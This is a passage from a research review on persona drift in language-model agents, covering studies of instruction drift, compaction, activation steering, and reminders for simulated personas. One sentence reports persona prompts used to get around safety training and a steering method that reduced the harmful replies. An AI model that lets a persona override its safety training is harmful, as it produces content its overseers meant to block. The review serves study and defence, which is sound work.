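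GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are much newer than the models Sclar and colleagues tested, yet changing a persona's format shifted their cooperation by about as much as formatting shifted the older models' accuracy. Differences between the tasks may explain why progress on questions with correct answers hasn't carried over to the game. A correct answer gives a capable model a reason to respond the same way in every format, but the strategic persona supports both cooperation and defection, so greater ability alone doesn't determine which the model should choose.

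A stated decision rule might provide what the persona lacks. Ye and colleagues did not test one, but a follow-up could add "cooperate unless the other player defected last round" to all three formats. If the differences between formats then disappeared, the missing rule probably caused them. If they remained, even an explicit rule would need testing in more than one format.

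## How assigned personas change over long sessions

A persona that shapes an agent's first few replies may lose its influence as the session grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one was told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. In every round, the researchers copied the conversation so far, replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, and scored the reply with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely a text is to be French.

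In 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-chat followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on, and began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt within eight rounds. Both models are now very old. Only some of the 100 prompts described a character, while the others set a language, an answer format or facts to remember.

### Attention to the system prompt

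A language model chooses its next token by combining information from all the tokens before it. Its attention heads do this by giving each earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 100-token system prompt would get 25% of the weight in a 400-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one.

Li and colleagues proposed that declining attention to the system prompt contributes to drift. They illustrated the decline with one attention head of the smaller Llama-2-7B in 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Conversation length alone would have produced a smooth decline, so the partner's messages seem to have contributed.

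They also tried to raise the prompt's share of attention with split-softmax, which replaces the share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to fit. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made Llama-2-70B-chat follow its prompt more closely but lowered its accuracy somewhat on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation worked better than split-softmax in later rounds. Extra attention would probably make any instruction more effective, whether or not a loss of attention caused the drift. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they observed only that attention and adherence to the prompt decline together.

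### The conversation as evidence, and the pull of the default

When a chatbot becomes joyful like its conversation partner, a simple explanation is that the model treats the accumulated text as new evidence about the character it is playing. Declining attention doesn't explain this change, though it might explain why a chatbot stops replying in French.

A software fault made it possible to test this. In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, started referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the program around the model, which sent the persona prompt only at the start of a session. On later turns, the model received the conversation history without the persona prompt.

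Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault. When the last exchange before the persona disappeared was an automated status check, 8 of 10 agents then treated Paul as another entity. When it was a conversation with a person and contained many details about the persona, none of 20 did. Attention to the persona prompt can't explain this difference, since the prompt was missing in both cases. When the program sent the persona on every turn, none of 46 tests failed, even after as many as 15 status checks.

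Agents that lost the character usually identified themselves as Claude. This fits another explanation, that post-training makes the default assistant so likely that the model returns to it when there is little evidence for a different character. But the remaining system prompt in these tests came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and may partly explain why the agents identified as Claude. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with assigned personas gradually came to behave as they did without them, though less so in dialogues that kept the role play going.

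Ko and Geiping found signs that both a model's own style and its partner's style influence its replies in debates. When a model debated a copy of itself, the final replies were characteristic of that model across 20 topics, even when both copies had a neutral role. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

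These explanations are compatible. Attention could determine how strongly the persona prompt affects the model, the conversation could supply evidence for or against the character, and training could determine how the model behaves when the persona weakens. The conversation's role has the best support because Fraile Navarro deliberately varied the conversation. The evidence for the attention explanation still comes mainly from Llama 2.

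### The default assistant in long coding sessions

The default assistant is also a character, and it can drift even when nobody has assigned a persona. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using records of real coding sessions. Its main example is a Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

At 12 points in this session, the researchers copied the preceding text into a model's input and asked the model personal questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They discarded each copy afterward, so the questions could not affect the session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer like "I don't have preferences" scored 3, and just "Python" scored 0.

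They then repeated the questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the session. If five answers scored 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3 after the filler, and 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2 after the session, the gap would be 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8. Without this comparison, a low score after the session might only show that the model behaves differently after 30,000 characters of any text.

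The filler contains no agent work, so it doesn't control for exposure to such work. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers by similar amounts. The gap therefore reflects exposure to real agent work in general, not the history of one session.

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models from ten organisations. Among the models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the developer nor the presence of a reasoning phase predicted the size of the gap.

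Most of these models were continuing a transcript that another model had written. A GPT model that becomes more opinionated after reading thousands of Claude's replies may be imitating Claude, and might not drift in the same way during its own session. The researchers' larger collection of 57 sessions includes 25 from OpenAI's Codex, which shows that the effect is not limited to Claude's transcripts. However, the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested how the 23 models drift over their own sessions.

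The size of the drift also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge. When five judge models scored the answers, their scores differed even on the direction of the drift, and the combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale. Their scores were more consistent on which models drift most. In a later test with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models do not all drift less.

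The practical harm seems limited. The models still scored nearly perfectly on questions about their identity. After the coding session, the four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction. But when agents continued a coding task with tools, the real session made their next action more accurate, probably because the session contained information about the task.

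### Compaction and a 78-token reminder

When a session gets too long for the model's input, the program compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. This did not appear to reset the assistant. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03, and Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as negligible.

One possible reason compaction did not remove the drift is that the drift had not built up steadily. It was already present at the earliest measurement in each session and declined slightly afterwards. A summary of coding work is also still text about coding work, and the agent soon adds more.

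A reminder of about 78 tokens had a much larger effect, raising nearly all the models' scores almost to the maximum. The reminder said that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and included an example of how to answer with a single command.

However, the reminder nearly gives away the answer to a question about the model's favourite language. It also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. On four other output formats, it improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure but no persona content worked just as well. The reminder therefore seems to make models follow instructions more closely in general, so the test is weak evidence that the reminder restores a character.

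### Why therapy conversations drift more than coding

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as the default assistant. For each role, they averaged the model's activity over the replies that expressed that role. The assistant axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

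Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (8, 3) for the assistant and (2, 3) for the roles. The axis would be the difference, (6, 0), so only the first number would matter. A reply at (3, 5) would be close to the role-play end because 3 is closer to 2 than to 8. Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but the method is the same.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the activity along it. When they asked Qwen to act as a debugger and tell them its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After they shifted its activity away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

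Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model describe its inner experience pushed it away from that end. Much of this drift is therefore a response to the current topic, and the model appears to move steadily during a therapy conversation partly because users disclose more as it goes on.

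The stable coding conversations may not contradict Ding and colleagues' results. Lu and colleagues measured activity while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model might behave like a normal assistant during a task and still answer such questions differently afterwards. The sessions also differed greatly in length, and the studies used different models.

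Lu and colleagues kept a model's internal activity from moving too far from its default assistant character. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, with no loss on general benchmarks. But because the method protects the default character, it would probably make an agent less able to stay in an assigned role, such as a reckless investor.

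### Reminders for a simulated student

Studies of assigned characters face the opposite problem, since the character can drift towards the default assistant. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) simulated a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about a school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played the student in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages.

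After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms, for a total score of 0 to 54. The researchers compared three kinds of intervention.

- The full persona prompt again.
- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona.
- A new instruction from a monitoring model, which compared the current rating of each symptom with its rating at the start.

They gave the first two interventions either on a fixed schedule or whenever the total had moved far enough from its starting value. The monitoring model's instructions always depended on detected drift. Each intervention was visible to the student for only one reply.

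| Intervention | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

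Intervening only after drift appeared was not reliably better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, although it usually led to more interventions. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the effects of both were brief. On the fixed schedule, the average rating barely changed across intervals that included an intervention but fell by about five points across the others.

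The 87% figure overstates the specific instructions' overall effect because it covers only the period after the eighth message, when interventions could begin to work. By then, much of the students' expressed symptoms had already faded. Over the whole conversation, the rating fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and 19.9 points without any intervention, so the instructions reduced the decline by about 61%.

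The monitoring model was also given the same 18 symptoms that the judges would rate next, so its instructions could specify exactly what the student should show. Leins and colleagues call this result exploratory and say that the parts of the method need separate tests. Still, it makes sense that an instruction to lose track of the friend's question works better than a reminder to stay in character, because it names a specific behavior.

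Some of the apparent drift may come from a change of subject. A model playing a student has fewer chances to mention daydreaming once the conversation moves on from a dull lesson. In a related experiment with five models, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) replaced the free conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, which reduced the decline by up to 97%. The models could evidently still play the character when asked about relevant situations.

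The students' descriptions of themselves also stayed stable while their observed behaviour changed. *Stable Personas* (2026) had found the same pattern, and notes that a neutral conversation partner may give the character little reason to show its symptoms. As with the personality questionnaires, asking an agent about its traits can make it seem to follow its persona more closely than it does.

### Measuring the distance between answers

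Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured drift by comparing an agent's answers to the same questions before and during a conversation. One of these questions is "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get lists that point in similar directions. For lists *u* and *v*, drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

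$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the first answer becomes (3, 4) and a later one becomes (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both lists have length 5, so the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and drift is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If the later answer were (5, 0), drift would be 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. A later answer of (6, 8) would give a drift of 0 because it points in the same direction as (3, 4).

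This measure needs no judge model, but it doesn't distinguish a change of character from other changes in meaning. A persona who has solved a problem during the conversation might reasonably give a new answer about motivation. The measure can also miss important changes, because "I would cooperate" and "I would not cooperate" may score as similar even though they describe opposite choices.

In simulations with two agents, a program may give both the same transcript with the same speaker labels. If one agent plays a worried client, its lines can then appear under the user label and its adviser's lines under the assistant label. Since the model has learned to write the assistant's replies, the client may start giving advice. Luo and Laban tested a simple remedy, which is to relabel the transcript for each agent so that its own lines always appear as its own.

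With GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, relabelling reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and question. It had a much clearer effect on role confusion. Human annotators found that an agent had taken over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations without relabelling, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelling.

Like Paul's missing prompt, this problem comes from the program that assembles the model's input. Some drift has other causes. Li and colleagues put each chatbot's own lines in the right place, and the chatbots still drifted. But it makes sense to check the complete input before trying to strengthen the persona.

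### Drift in choices

Most drift studies score what an agent writes. Few track the choices it makes under an assigned persona over a long task, and none of the experiments above compares choices made early in a session with those made later.

*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how assigned personas change over long sessions. The study had GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B trade Apple or Tesla shares as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. On each of 102 trading days, the agent saw the price, news, company filings and the result of its previous decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The study ran every combination five times.

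Every persona changed the agent's actions when it was placed in the system prompt without further guidance. The overconfident investor traded more often than the agent with no persona, and the herd follower was more likely to buy after a price rise and sell after a fall. The loss-averse investor did not react to losses reliably differently from the agent with no persona. People disagree about what a loss-averse person should do after a loss, and a general description of the trait doesn't settle it.

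Gemini's overconfident investor bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, reducing overconfidence to "always buy" and ignoring the news. GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident investor failed in the opposite way, behaving so differently from run to run that its final return on Tesla had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues show how unreliable a persona can be over a long series of decisions, but they don't directly test drift. They compare whole runs and don't check whether the investor's rule changed between January and May. Each day's prompt also includes the persona and a short summary of the account, so no growing conversation can displace the persona.

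A suitable test would put copies of an agent in the same situation early and late in a session, so that the test doesn't affect the session itself. Suppose the careful buyer from the first section gradually shifts from top quality towards value for money. A developer wouldn't see the change in the first shop, because both rules lead to the same kettle there. In the second shop, the share of runs that choose the 80-euro kettle might fall from 50% to 20%, but the developer would need about 40 copies at each point for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

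A developer who detected a change in the buyer's choices could not tell whether the buyer had abandoned the persona. The persona is compatible with the choices before and after the change, and it includes no rule to check them against.

An agent can lose its persona completely without showing it in ordinary conversation. Of 18 Fraile Navarro agents that had returned to normal conversation, only 1 still identified as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona on every turn. That question has a known right answer, and a stated decision rule makes it possible to check choices in the same way. If the prompt is "Buy the cheapest kettle with a quality of at least 7", buying the 80-euro kettle in the second shop is a mistake, and a higher rate of such mistakes late in the session is evidence of drift.
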